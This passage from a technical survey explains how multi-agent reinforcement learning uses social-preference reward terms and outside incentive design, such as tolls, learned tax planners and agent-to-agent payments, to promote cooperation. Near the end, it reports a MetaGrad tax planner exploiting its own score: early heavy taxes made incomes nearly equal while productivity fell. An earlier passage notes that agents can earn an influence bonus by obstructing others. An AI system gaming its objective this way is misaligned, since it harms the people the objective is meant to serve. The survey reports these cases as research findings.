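The agent then learns to increase $u_i$. Most of these terms come from psychology and behavioural economics, where researchers use them to explain why people cooperate when purely selfish players would not.

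A prisoner's dilemma shows how much the choice of extra reward term matters. Two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without an extra term, each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

### A share of the others' rewards

The simplest term adds a fraction $\eta$ of what everyone else receives:

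$$u_i = r_i + \eta \sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is the team reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents still do better by defecting when $\eta$ is below 1/4, and by cooperating when it is above 2/3, whatever the other does. Between these values, an agent's best reply is the opposite of what the other does, so in equilibrium one agent cooperates and the other defects.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested values of $\eta$ from 0 to 2 with five agents in Clean Up and the commons game. The best value was 0.85 in both, but every solution to Clean Up with a total above 20 left at least one agent with zero or less. When $\eta$ is close to 1, an agent's reward is almost the same whoever eats an apple, so the group has no incentive to share the apples out. This is also why the Clean Up group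 with the largest harvest had a low Nash welfare.

Changing one agent's reward is sometimes enough. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) showed that a single agent rewarded for its partners' results makes good outcomes more likely in games like the Stag Hunt. In Leibo and colleagues' Stag Hunt, where two cooperators get 4 each, an agent with $\eta = 1$ gets 8 by cooperating and 3 by defecting if its partner cooperates, and 3 or 2 if its partner defects. It therefore cooperates, and its selfish partner's best reply is to cooperate too. In the prisoner's dilemma the same agent would also cooperate, but its selfish partner would defect and take 5.

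### Penalising inequality

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a term that depends on differences between agents. Inequity aversion subtracts a penalty for being behind others, with weight $\alpha$, and another for being ahead of them, with weight $\beta$:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 more than the cooperator, so its reward is now $5 - 5\beta$. Two cooperators earn the same amount, so each still gets 3. Cooperating is therefore a best reply to cooperation when $3 \ge 5 - 5\beta$, which means $\beta \ge 0.4$.

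If the other agent defects, however, cooperating gives $-5\alpha$ and defecting gives 1. Mutual defection stays an equilibrium however large the penalties are. The table compares this with sharing rewards:

| Outcome for the agent | Own payoff only | Plus half the other's | Plus all of the other's | Inequity aversion, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |
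| It defects, the other cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Equilibria | both defect | one of each | both cooperate | both cooperate, or both defect |

Inequity aversion has turned the dilemma into a coordination problem, in which the agents have to find the better of two equilibria. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no penalty for being behind ($\alpha = 0$), an agent does better by cooperating only if the other agent cooperates more than two-thirds of the time. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 raises this threshold to 87.5%, because a lone cooperator is now penalised for being behind. Two learners that start by acting at random would probably end up defecting.

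In games that last longer, agents receive rewards at different moments, so comparing them step by step would mean little. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore compared running sums that fade over time,

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly old rewards fade. They trained groups of five in Clean Up and the commons game, using versions where an agent could pay 1 to fine another 50. The two penalties turned out to suit different games.

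In Clean Up, when all five agents were penalized for being ahead, two of them cleaned consistently and the group's total reward rose. An agent that is ahead can close the gap fastest by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others. The penalty for being behind didn't help, since penalizing an agent that is behind does not make cleaning more attractive to it.

In the commons game, the penalty for being ahead helped only a little. This penalty depends on which agents happen to be near apples, so it is a noisy signal of when to hold back. The penalty for being behind helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the ones that overharvested, and the apples lasted longer. But the fines used up much of the gain, and Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient.

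The researchers suspected that the penalties work because they arrive long before the agents feel the effects of a dirty river or a stripped patch. When they delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. They also acknowledge that success depends on the task and that agents penalized for being ahead are easy to exploit, so nearly the whole group needs that penalty.

### Social value orientation

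Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists competitive people, who want to get further ahead, prosocial people, who want the largest total, and altruists, who want the most for others. In reinforcement learning, an angle can represent all of these. If $\bar{e}_{-i}$ is the average running sum of the other agents, then

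$$\theta_i = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar{e}_{-i}}{e_i}\right), \qquad u_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta_i^{\text{target}} - \theta_i\big|.$$

The angle is 0° for an agent that has everything, 90° for one that has nothing, and 45° when results are equal. The designer picks the target angle and the penalty's weight $w$. With a target of 45° in the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty for exploiting a cooperator is $w\pi/4$, so cooperating becomes a best reply to cooperation once $w$ reaches about 2.5. Mutual defection again remains an equilibrium, because two defectors are also at 45°. The penalty depends only on the ratio of an agent's result to the others', so an agent with 2 apples to the others' 1 gets the same penalty as one with 200 to their 100.

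In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target for how reward should be split between itself and others, then compared uniform groups with mixed ones in two games. Agents from mixed groups learned policies that performed and generalised better. The designer therefore has to choose the mix of targets in a group as well as their average.

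Some researchers use a simpler version that adds $\alpha(\cos\phi\; e_i + \sin\phi\; \bar{e}_{-i})$ to the reward. It has no target and amounts to sharing rewards at a ratio set by the angle $\phi$.

### A bonus for influencing others

All of these terms require each agent to know what the others earned. Jaques and colleagues looked for one that doesn't and settled on influence. Agent $k$ earns a bonus when its action changes what another agent $j$ is likely to do:

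$$u_k = \alpha\, r_k + \beta \sum_{j \ne k} D_{\text{KL}}\Big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde{a}_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde{a}_k, s_j)\,p(\tilde{a}_k \mid s_j)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights of the agent's own reward and the bonus. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case the distribution of $j$'s next action given what $k$ did and the average of that distribution over everything $k$ might have done. Suppose $k$ had two equally likely actions, and $j$ goes left with probability 0.9 after the one $k$ took and 0.1 after the other. The average probability of going left is 0.5, and the bonus is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. If $j$ ignores $k$, the bonus is zero.

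In one version, the program read the probabilities from $j$'s own policy. Another applied the bonus to messages instead of movements. In a third, each agent trained a network to predict the others' actions, so it could compute the bonus by itself. The final group rewards, with the earlier inequity-averse agents for comparison, were:

| Extra term | Clean Up | Commons game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 485 |
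| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with predicted actions | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat plain learners in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. In Clean Up, one agent with the bonus learned to move only when going after an apple. Its movements signalled apples that other agents could not see, which gave it influence over where they went.

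The formula doesn't require the influence to be helpful, so an agent can also earn the reward by blocking a corridor and changing what the others do. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that messages are safer because a listener that learns only from its own reward will ignore messages that don't help it. In their tests, the agents that messages influenced most also tended to earn more. They add that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, since a sender that misleads others loses its influence over time.

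### Combining altruism with fairness

Sharing rewards can produce a large total that is badly divided, and inequity aversion can produce equality at a low level. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine the two in one formula. For two agents it is

$$u = \big(\alpha\, R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho},$$

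where $\alpha$ is the weight on the agent's own return and $\rho$, which is at most 1, controls fairness. At $\rho = 1$ the formula is a weighted sum. As $\rho$ falls, unequal returns count for less, until only the lower one matters. The returns are those still to come in the episode, so an agent that cleans now gets credit for apples that grow later. A separate term of the same form handles negative returns.

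The two parameters can work against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.6$, cooperating against a defector is worth 2.8 and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is best whatever the other agent does. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.2 for more fairness reduces the value of cooperating against a defector to 0.84, which makes mutual defection an equilibrium again and brings back the coordination problem.

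Wei and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$ for two agents in a version of Clean Up where half of all attempts to clean fail. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten under inequity aversion and none under the average team reward. Together they earned 0.31 per step, compared with 0.14 under inequity aversion and 0.18 under the team reward. In the commons game they earned 0.72, compared with 0.43 under inequity aversion and 0.58 under the team reward, but that result comes from a single random seed.

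In Clean Up, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.9 made the agents clean more and share the work better, but at very low values both the apples and the work were divided very unequally. Lowering $\rho$ made the division more even without changing the amount of cleaning. In the commons game with five agents, varying $\rho$ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even −10 did not fully prevent the decline in the harvest. Nearly all the good results are for pairs, and in larger groups the rewards of many other agents would add noise, as they do with a team reward.

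### Judging others by one's own rewards

A robot can see that another robot has reached a charging station, but it has no access to the number that the other robot's program assigned to this. The self-referenced preferences of Mohamed and colleagues are meant for this situation. Each agent $i$ trains a network $f_i$ to predict its own reward from its observation, action and next observation. It then applies the network to what agent $j$ saw and did:

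$$\hat{r}_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j').$$

This estimates what $i$ would have earned in $j$'s place. If all agents get the same rewards for the same events, it also estimates what $j$ earned. During training, each agent still needs the others' observations and actions, so the method keeps only the rewards private.

The running sum of these estimates, $e_{ij}$, can replace the true sum in any of the social terms. But a running sum looks only backwards, and an agent that has just cleaned the river seems badly off although apples are about to grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore add a look-ahead,

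$$x_{ij} = e_{ij} + \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\gamma\, V_i(o_j'),$$

where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s own estimate of the return it could expect from $j$'s new position.

Agent $i$ can use the estimates to add the social term to its reward, or it can leave the reward unchanged and use them to adjust how strongly the policy update favours each action. In the second case, an action gains credit when the others' next steps go better than $i$'s critic predicted. Inequity aversion worked only when added to the reward, where being ahead lowers the return. A simple bonus for the others' average result generally did better when applied through the policy update.

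The tests covered three games, with eight fresh runs per setting. In Escape Room, three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Plain learners never pulled it. Two of the self-referenced methods reached the maximum total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards. An agent that has left through the door once has learned that leaving is worth 10, so it can recognise the benefit when another agent leaves. However, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. Keeping a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes spread the loss among the agents, but the group then fell short of the maximum.

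In Clean Up, estimates worked better than true rewards when the social term was inequity aversion. With true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating, because anyone who ate an apple was immediately ahead of the cleaners. The look-ahead removed most of this false gap. The group using estimates produced more, and its poorest agent earned more than twice as much as the poorest agent in the group using true rewards.

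The commons game was harder. The best self-referenced method doubled the total of plain learners, and its agents ate their apples four times later on average. Agents that shared their true rewards reached an even higher total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent. The reward networks estimated rewards poorly because the 50-point fines had too much influence on what they learned.

The look-ahead also failed when agents could see only a 15 by 15 window, and inequity aversion collapsed even though the reward estimates were as accurate as before. Agents judged each other's prospects from views of different parts of the map, so they reacted to differences that did not exist. Adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards ruined their cooperation too. The bonus for others' results, which was applied in the update, kept working.

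### Letting agents learn how much to share

In all these methods someone has to choose the weights. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, let the agents adjust them during training. Agent $i$ divides its reward among the group, with a share $A_{ij}$ going to agent $j$, and learns from what it keeps and receives:

$$\tilde{r}_i = \sum_j A_{ji}\, r_j, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1.$$

The shares of each reward add up to 1, so the total reward stays the same, unlike in schemes where agents give each other bonuses that don't come out of their own rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, once both agents give away more than 40% of their rewards, each does best by cooperating whatever the other does, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

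The agents begin by keeping 99%. Each then tries a slightly different split for a random number of training steps. If its return falls, it moves the split in the opposite direction, and otherwise it makes no change. Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from the price of anarchy, which they define with losses, so that 1 is ideal and higher is worse. For an agent with mixed loss $f_i$ and strategy $x_i$, they minimise the bound

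$$\rho_i = 1 + \Delta t\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{d}{dt}\log f_i + \frac{\|\nabla_{x_i} f_i\|^2}{\bar{\mu} f_i}\right),$$

where $\Delta t$ is a small learning step and $\bar{\mu}$ a constant. The bound rises when the agent's loss is growing or when the agent could still lower it a lot by itself. It covers only the stretch of strategies that the agents are passing through, so a low value doesn't rule out a much better outcome elsewhere.

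One test used a road network where a new shortcut makes everyone slower. Four drivers take 65 minutes each before the shortcut opens. Each driver then gains by switching to it, but all four end up taking 80 minutes. When drivers could share losses, their average returned to near the best possible. In Clean Up, agents trained directly on the group's total reward split into three eaters and two cleaners, while the sharing agents took turns and all earned something.

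The cooperation was not always stable. Gemp and colleagues reported that agents swung between cooperating and defecting under various settings in a game where two agents collect coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, saw D3C agents quickly reach cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then lose it. They were testing a rival method, but their finding fits the earlier one.

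The D3C rule aims at the total. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, replaced the total with other goals and asked which of them sharing can reach. In a prisoner's dilemma where each agent chooses a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, suppose agent 1 gives away a share $a$ of its loss and agent 2 a share $b$. The equilibrium levels are

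$$x_1 = \frac{b}{1-a+b}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{a}{1-b+a}.$$

Both agents cooperate at most half the time when $a + b \le 1$ and at least half the time otherwise, so no split can make one agent mostly cooperate while the other mostly defects. If agents may also discard part of their losses, every combination becomes reachable. Sharing changes nothing when all agents already have the same reward, because any mixture of identical rewards is the same reward.

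On the road network, Kwon and colleagues trained agents for lower inequality, lower emissions, or a short total commute combined with low inequality. On each goal, the agents trained for it did best. The combined goal even led to shorter commutes than aiming at commute time alone. In Clean Up with seven agents, those trained for both total reward and equality produced about as much as agents trained with a team reward and divided it far more evenly. They also had the highest average score when paired with unfamiliar partners, although the results come from only three runs.

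### Whether a hand-picked motive carries over

Caftory and colleagues object to this whole approach. They argue that a hand-written social term contains the designer's guess about how individual acts add up to a group result. That guess fits one environment, group size and pattern of behaviour, and often fails when any of these changes. They argue this in general terms and do not test it across games.

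A penalty for being behind is based on the assumption that whoever is behind has been exploited, and it can reward defection when that assumption is wrong. In Demir and colleagues' example, one prisoner has an earlier conviction. If that prisoner betrays a silent partner, the gap between their sentences narrows from 5 years to 2, so a penalty of $\alpha$ for each year of being behind raises the prisoner's gain from betrayal from 1 to $1 + 3\alpha$.

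The strongest evidence for the objection comes from inequity aversion in the commons game. Hughes and colleagues found that it helped groups of five. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, seven agents with true rewards and the same kind of penalty ended with an average total of −1,935, because they hardly harvested or kept fining each other, even though the researchers had tuned the weights for that game. A designer who had relied on the earlier result would have been badly misled, though it isn't clear which change caused the worse result, because the studies also differ in learning algorithm and in how much agents could see.

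Other results suggest that the weights need not be exact. In the prisoner's dilemma, any $\beta$ above 0.4 works. Jaques and colleagues report that agents rewarded for influence still beat plain learners on average across their five best settings, though this is a mild test because those settings had already performed best in a search. Mohamed and colleagues reused their Clean Up weights after doubling the value of apples to two of the agents, and the self-referenced groups still divided their returns more evenly than groups with true rewards.

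That last test changed the rewards within one game, but the best weights differed a good deal between games. For influence with predicted actions, the best weight was 0.62 in Clean Up and 2.52 in the commons game. Mohamed and colleagues tuned their weights afresh for each game and group size, so their results can't show that one setting would work everywhere. A weight also has a different effect when it applies to a running sum of rewards, because each apple keeps counting at later steps. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95, an apple contributes 1 at first, then 0.95, then about 0.90 and so on, which comes to 20 over all steps. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalties for eating one apple can therefore add up to one apple's worth of reward, so the 0.4 from the prisoner's dilemma is no guide to setting $\beta$ there.

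Caftory and colleagues are therefore mostly right about carrying a tuned term to a new game, but their objection is weaker when the designer can retune the term. It is also weaker for D3C, whose agents adjust their own shares, although someone still has to set the learning rate and the trial length.

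## Paying, taxing and fining agents from outside

The owner of five robots can give them an aversion to inequality and adjust it when it stops working, but a city can only add to the incentives its drivers already have, for example by charging them to use a busy road. A taxi firm with freelance drivers and an electricity company with household customers are in the same position as the city. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) calls whoever sets such payments an incentive designer.

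### A problem on two levels

In their model, each agent has a reward $R_i$ that the designer cannot change. The designer adds a payment $\Theta_i$, which depends on what the agents do and on some adjustable numbers $w$, such as the toll on each road:

$$R_{i,w}(s, \vec{a}) = R_i(s, \vec{a}) + \Theta_i(s, \vec{a}, w).$$

A negative payment is a tax, toll or fine. The agents learn from the combined reward, and the designer's problem is

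$$\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\vec{\pi}) - \lambda \Psi(w, \vec{\pi})\,\big] \quad \text{where } \vec{\pi} \text{ is a Nash equilibrium under the payments } w.$$

Here $G$ is the system-level objective, $\Psi$ is the total the designer pays out, and $\lambda$ is the weight the designer gives to keeping that total low. The problem has two levels because the designer chooses $w$ but not $\vec{\pi}$. The agents learn anew under each choice of payments, and the designer's score depends on the policies they end up with.

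Mechanism design, the branch of economics behind auctions, studies a related problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define a mechanism as the set of actions open to each agent plus a rule that turns those actions into an outcome. An auctioneer, for example, may have people submit sealed bids and award the item to the highest bidder. The rules have to draw out private information, such as what the item is worth to each bidder, from people who may gain by hiding it. Mguni and colleagues instead study a designer who leaves the road network as it is and changes only the payoffs. They assume the designer already knows what the drivers want, or has a good approximation.

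In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that truthful reporting is generally not an issue for simulated learners, for two reasons. Everyone may know the payoffs of a social dilemma, and an agent has no fixed preferences to report if the designer keeps changing its reward. The first reason is fair for a simulation. The second is weaker, because the part of the reward that the designer can't change stays fixed, and a real fishing company has good reasons to keep its costs private.

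### Setting a toll

On the road with twelve potential drivers, each of $n$ users gets $10 - n$ and an agent at home gets nothing. Suppose the city charges every user a toll $\tau$. The number of users is stable if nobody on the road would rather leave and nobody at home would rather join:

$$10 - n - \tau \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad 9 - n - \tau \le 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 9 - n \le \tau \le 10 - n.$$

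Any toll strictly between 4 and 5 therefore leaves five users, which is the best number. A toll of 4 could also leave six, and a toll of 5 could also leave four.

| Toll | Users | Total payoff before tolls | Toll revenue | Left for the drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 or 10 | 9 or 0 | 0 | 9 or 0 |
| 2.5 | 7 | 21 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 25 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| 6.5 | 3 | 21 | 19.5 | 1.5 |

If nine agents were driving before, the toll of 4.5 raises the total from 9 to 25, but the city takes most of the 25. Unless it gives the money back, the drivers end up with less than they had before the toll. If the city divides the revenue equally among all twelve agents, each gets 1.875. A driver then ends with 2.375 and an agent at home with 1.875, so everyone is better off than before. The refund slightly weakens the toll, because each driver gets back a twelfth of its own payment, but the remaining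 4.125 is still enough to deter extra drivers.

Paying agents 4.5 to stay at home would have the same effect on their choices as the toll, but paying seven agents would cost 31.5 for a gain of 16. A designer with $\lambda = 0$ doesn't mind, since the money is only transferred. A designer with $\lambda = 1$ would score $25 - 31.5 = -6.5$ and would do better to leave the road congested. Mguni and colleagues call payments weakly budget balanced if the designer never pays out more than it collects, which is true of the toll but not of this subsidy.

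To calculate the toll, the city has to know how quickly the drivers' payoffs fall as traffic grows. If it wrongly believes that each user gets $12 - n$, it will aim for six users and charge, say, 5.5. Four agents will then drive, for a total of 24. This mistake loses little of the possible payoff, and the city could correct it by trying other tolls, as long as it can observe the total payoff. Counting cars isn't enough, because that wouldn't reveal that five is the best number. The city doesn't need to know which drivers value the road most, since those drivers will tend to be the ones who pay.

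### Searching for payments by trial

Mguni and colleagues automate this kind of trial and error in a simulator. Their method treats the agents' learning as a black box:

1. Choose some payments $w$.
2. Train simulated agents under those payments until their behaviour settles.
3. Measure the designer's score.
4. Update a statistical estimate of how the score depends on $w$, and use it to choose the next payments to try.

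The last step is Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation. It tends to try payments that look good so far or that the designer knows little about.

In one test, on a small road network, selfish agents all used the same middle link and congested it. The method learned a toll on that link which spread the traffic evenly. On a network modelled on part of London, with 8 junctions and 13 roads, it needed 150 trials to find which three roads to toll. In another test, 2,000 agents were each rewarded for being near an attractive spot but away from crowds, and the designer wanted a different distribution from the one this produced. The learned payments achieved the designer's distribution almost exactly.

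The theory covers Markov potential games, in which a single function changes by exactly as much as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Traffic is a standard example. Mguni and colleagues prove that a small change in the payments moves the equilibria only slightly, so each trial helps predict the effect of similar payments. This result doesn't hold for twelve drivers who must each either drive or stay at home, since six drive at a toll of 3.9 and five at 4.1. Such jumps were less of a problem in the traffic experiments, where each agent directed a flow that it could split between roads. A search may still succeed when there are jumps, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

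The method's main drawback is that every trial trains the whole population again. The toll it finds may also not be the best one for the city's real drivers if they settle into different behaviour from the simulated ones.

### Looking ahead through the agents' learning

Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid waiting for the agents to settle. Their method, MetaGrad, adjusts the payments while the agents are still learning, by calculating how a payment changes an agent's next policy update and how that update changes the group score. If $\eta$ stands for the parameters of the payment rule and $\hat\theta_i$ for agent $i$'s policy parameters after its update, the gradient is

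$$\nabla_\eta J = \sum_i \big(\nabla_\eta \hat\theta_i\big)^{\!\top}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta_i} J \;-\; \nabla_\eta(\text{cost of the payments}).$$

The agents update their policies under the current payments, then play another episode with the new policies. The designer uses the results of that episode to change the payments.

A single agent shows why this helps. Suppose it pulls a lever with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. Pulling costs it 1, brings the group $B$, and earns a payment of $\eta$. The agent's expected reward is $p(\eta - 1)$, so a learning step of size $\alpha$ gives

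$$\hat\theta = \theta + \alpha\, p(1-p)(\eta - 1).$$

If $\hat p$ is the new probability, the group's expected gain is $B\hat p$, and leaving aside the cost of the payment, its slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = B\,\hat p(1 - \hat p)\,\cdot\,\alpha\, p(1-p).$$

This is positive even when $\eta$ is well below 1 and the agent is learning not to pull the lever, so MetaGrad has a signal to raise the payment before any payment has worked.

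When the designer is itself an ordinary reinforcement learner, its reward for an episode doesn't show whether its payment in that episode helped, because the payment changes the agents' behaviour only in later episodes. Yang and colleagues compared such a designer with MetaGrad in a version of Escape Room where two of five agents have to pull the lever so that the other three can leave. MetaGrad reached the best possible score of 26, which is 30 for the three who leave, minus 2 for the lever and about 2 for the payments. The ordinary learner failed to solve the game except in one run in eight, which used the same random seed as the search for its settings. In Clean Up with two agents, MetaGrad paid one to clean while the other ate, whereas the ordinary learner left both behaving selfishly.

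MetaGrad needs more access than the black-box search because it uses the agents' policy parameters and the gradients of their updates. Yang and colleagues note that the designer could instead fit models of the agents to their observed behaviour. The designer would have to do this for trading programs that belong to rival banks, and the accuracy of the gradient would then depend on how well the models predicted the programs' learning.

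### Learned tax schedules

The AI Economist, the simulated tax planner from 2020, used the simpler approach. Its planner was an ordinary reinforcement learner that set tax rates while the workers were learning too. The workers live in a grid world called Gather-Trade-Build, where they collect materials, trade them and build houses for coins. They differ in skill, so their incomes differ as well. At the start of each tax period the planner picks a rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it divides the revenue equally. A worker with income $z_i$ is left with

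$$\tilde z_i = z_i - T(z_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j T(z_j),$$

where $T(z)$ is the tax on an income of $z$. The planner's score is productivity times equality, on which its taxes beat the free market.

Yang and colleagues criticise the AI Economist for ignoring the two-level structure. When a planner learns alongside the workers, the workers must adapt to changing taxes as well as to each other. The AI Economist handles this by first training the workers without taxes and then gradually raising a cap on the tax rate, but Yang and colleagues consider such training schedules hard to tune. When they rebuilt the planner and trained it this way, it did not outperform the US federal tax schedule, although the original had. They were testing a rival method on a smaller map, with only four runs per method, so this is better evidence that the original result is fragile than that it was wrong.

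Without the gradual schedule, MetaGrad scored higher than the rebuilt planner and the federal rates. Its taxes led to more trading and building but less equality than the federal rates did. Low-skilled workers still had higher incomes, before and after redistribution, because they sold more. With the gradual schedule, MetaGrad again beat the rebuilt planner, but its score suddenly collapsed in one of its four runs.

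One MetaGrad run from this set also shows how a planner can exploit its own score. Taxes change the division of income at once but affect productivity only after the workers have adapted. Early in training, the planner taxed skilled workers so heavily that incomes were nearly equal, which sharply raised its score. The workers then learned that earning more was pointless, and productivity fell to its lowest point some 7,000 episodes later. The planner recovered by changing its taxes, but a real country would have suffered the losses in the meantime.

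Workers may also shift income between periods to reduce their tax. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 10 coins earned in a period and 20% on the next 29. A worker who earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 10 in tax. If it makes all its sales in one period instead, it earns 20 coins and pays 7. A schedule whose rates rise with income rewards workers for spreading their income evenly. A designer who sees workers bunch their sales should therefore check the tax brackets before drawing conclusions about productivity.

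Later work also addresses who sets the planner's goal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose letting the agents vote on it. In their version of the commons game, players choose between total harvest and equality, and a planner then taxes and redistributes apples every 50 steps to serve the winning goal. Their framework also limits how far the planner may move from the previous policy in one round. They leave open whether the players would vote honestly. A vote provides some of the legitimacy that a formula lacks, though it doesn't protect the minority from the winning goal.

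### Agents that pay each other

Payments need not come from a central designer. In Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, each agent learns a policy for acting and a separate rule for rewarding the others. Agent $j$ learns from its own reward plus whatever the others give it,

$$r_j^{\text{total}} = r_j + \sum_{i \ne j} g_{ij}(o_i, \vec{a}_{-i}),$$

where $g_{ij}$ is what agent $i$ gives $j$ after seeing the others' actions. The method, called LIO, improves $g_{ij}$ in much the same way as MetaGrad, which is its centralised successor. Agent $i$ works out how its gifts change $j$'s next update, and through it agent $i$'s own reward, and subtracts a cost for giving.

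Even a selfish agent can gain by paying its partner to cooperate. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where two cooperators get 3 each and a lone defector gets 5, a gift of 2.1 for cooperating is enough to make the partner cooperate whatever the giver does. A giver that defects then gets 5 and pays 2.1, leaving it with 2.9 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. If both agents pay each other, both cooperate, the gifts cancel out and each keeps 3.

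Yang, Li and colleagues prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in the repeated game when they use exact gradients. In experiments, LIO agents consistently solved Escape Room and found a nearly optimal division of labour in Clean Up. Agents that could give rewards only as an ordinary action had trouble, for the same reason as the designer that was an ordinary learner. LIO agents also need to know or estimate how the others learn. The penalty for giving rewards affects only how an LIO agent learns to give them, not how it learns to act, so a gift isn't quite a deduction from the giver's own reward.

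### When the rewards change

A payment that produces cooperation may become too small when rewards change. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma becomes ten times larger, the partner needs more than 20 to cooperate, so a gift of 2.1 is no longer enough. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma because the payoffs are in the same order. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, point out that this can happen when demand shifts, sensors wear out or a system moves from simulation to the real world.

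Their method, DRIVE, has agents exchange differences in reward instead of fixed amounts. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its reward $r_i$ to its neighbours. Each neighbour $j$ replies with $\Delta_{ij} = \bar r_j - r_i$, where $\bar r_j$ is its own average reward in the current stretch of training. The agent then learns from

$$u_i = r_i - \min_j \Delta_{ji} + \min_j \Delta_{ij}.$$

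The first minimum covers the replies it gave to others, and the second covers the replies it received. Each term is zero if there were no replies of that kind.

Suppose an agent keeps exploiting a cooperator, so that it gets 5 and the cooperator averages 0. The reply is $0 - 5 = -5$, which leaves the exploiter with 0 and the cooperator with 5. The two payoffs have changed places:

| Outcome for the agent | Original payoff | With DRIVE | With DRIVE, all payoffs ten times larger |
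|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, and it stays better when all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. By contrast, in an earlier method called MATE, agents exchange tokens of fixed value. In this game a token must be worth at least 1 to support cooperation, and at least 10 after the payoffs are rescaled.

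Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game and the commons game. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the larger games, and MATE was slightly ahead in the commons game with twelve agents. The researchers then changed the rewards during training, for example by raising them steadily to five times their original size or letting them decay to about 2% of it. DRIVE was hardly affected, except for brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. MATE got much worse in all but one combination of game and reward change. LIO maintained its performance only in the coin game with four agents.

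DRIVE depends on honest replies. Because the lowest reply counts, a single agent that understates its average can impose a large penalty on a neighbour that did nothing wrong, which Altmann and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. An agent that earns more because it is more skilled would get negative replies, just like one that exploits others, and their analysis assumes that the agents are alike. With more than two agents, the payments don't balance. If one agent gets 5 by exploiting two others who get 0, each victim adds 5 to its reward while the exploiter loses only 5. This is harmless when rewards are numbers in a training program, but with real money someone would have to supply the other 5.

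### Cheap cooperation and welfare

A designer who spends money on incentives usually wants a lot of cooperation at a low cost. In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025), Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues ask whether such incentives also maximise social welfare, which they define as the population's total payoff minus the amount spent on incentives. They continue the analysis in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026). Their agents change their behaviour by copying others, especially those who earn more, rather than by reinforcement learning.

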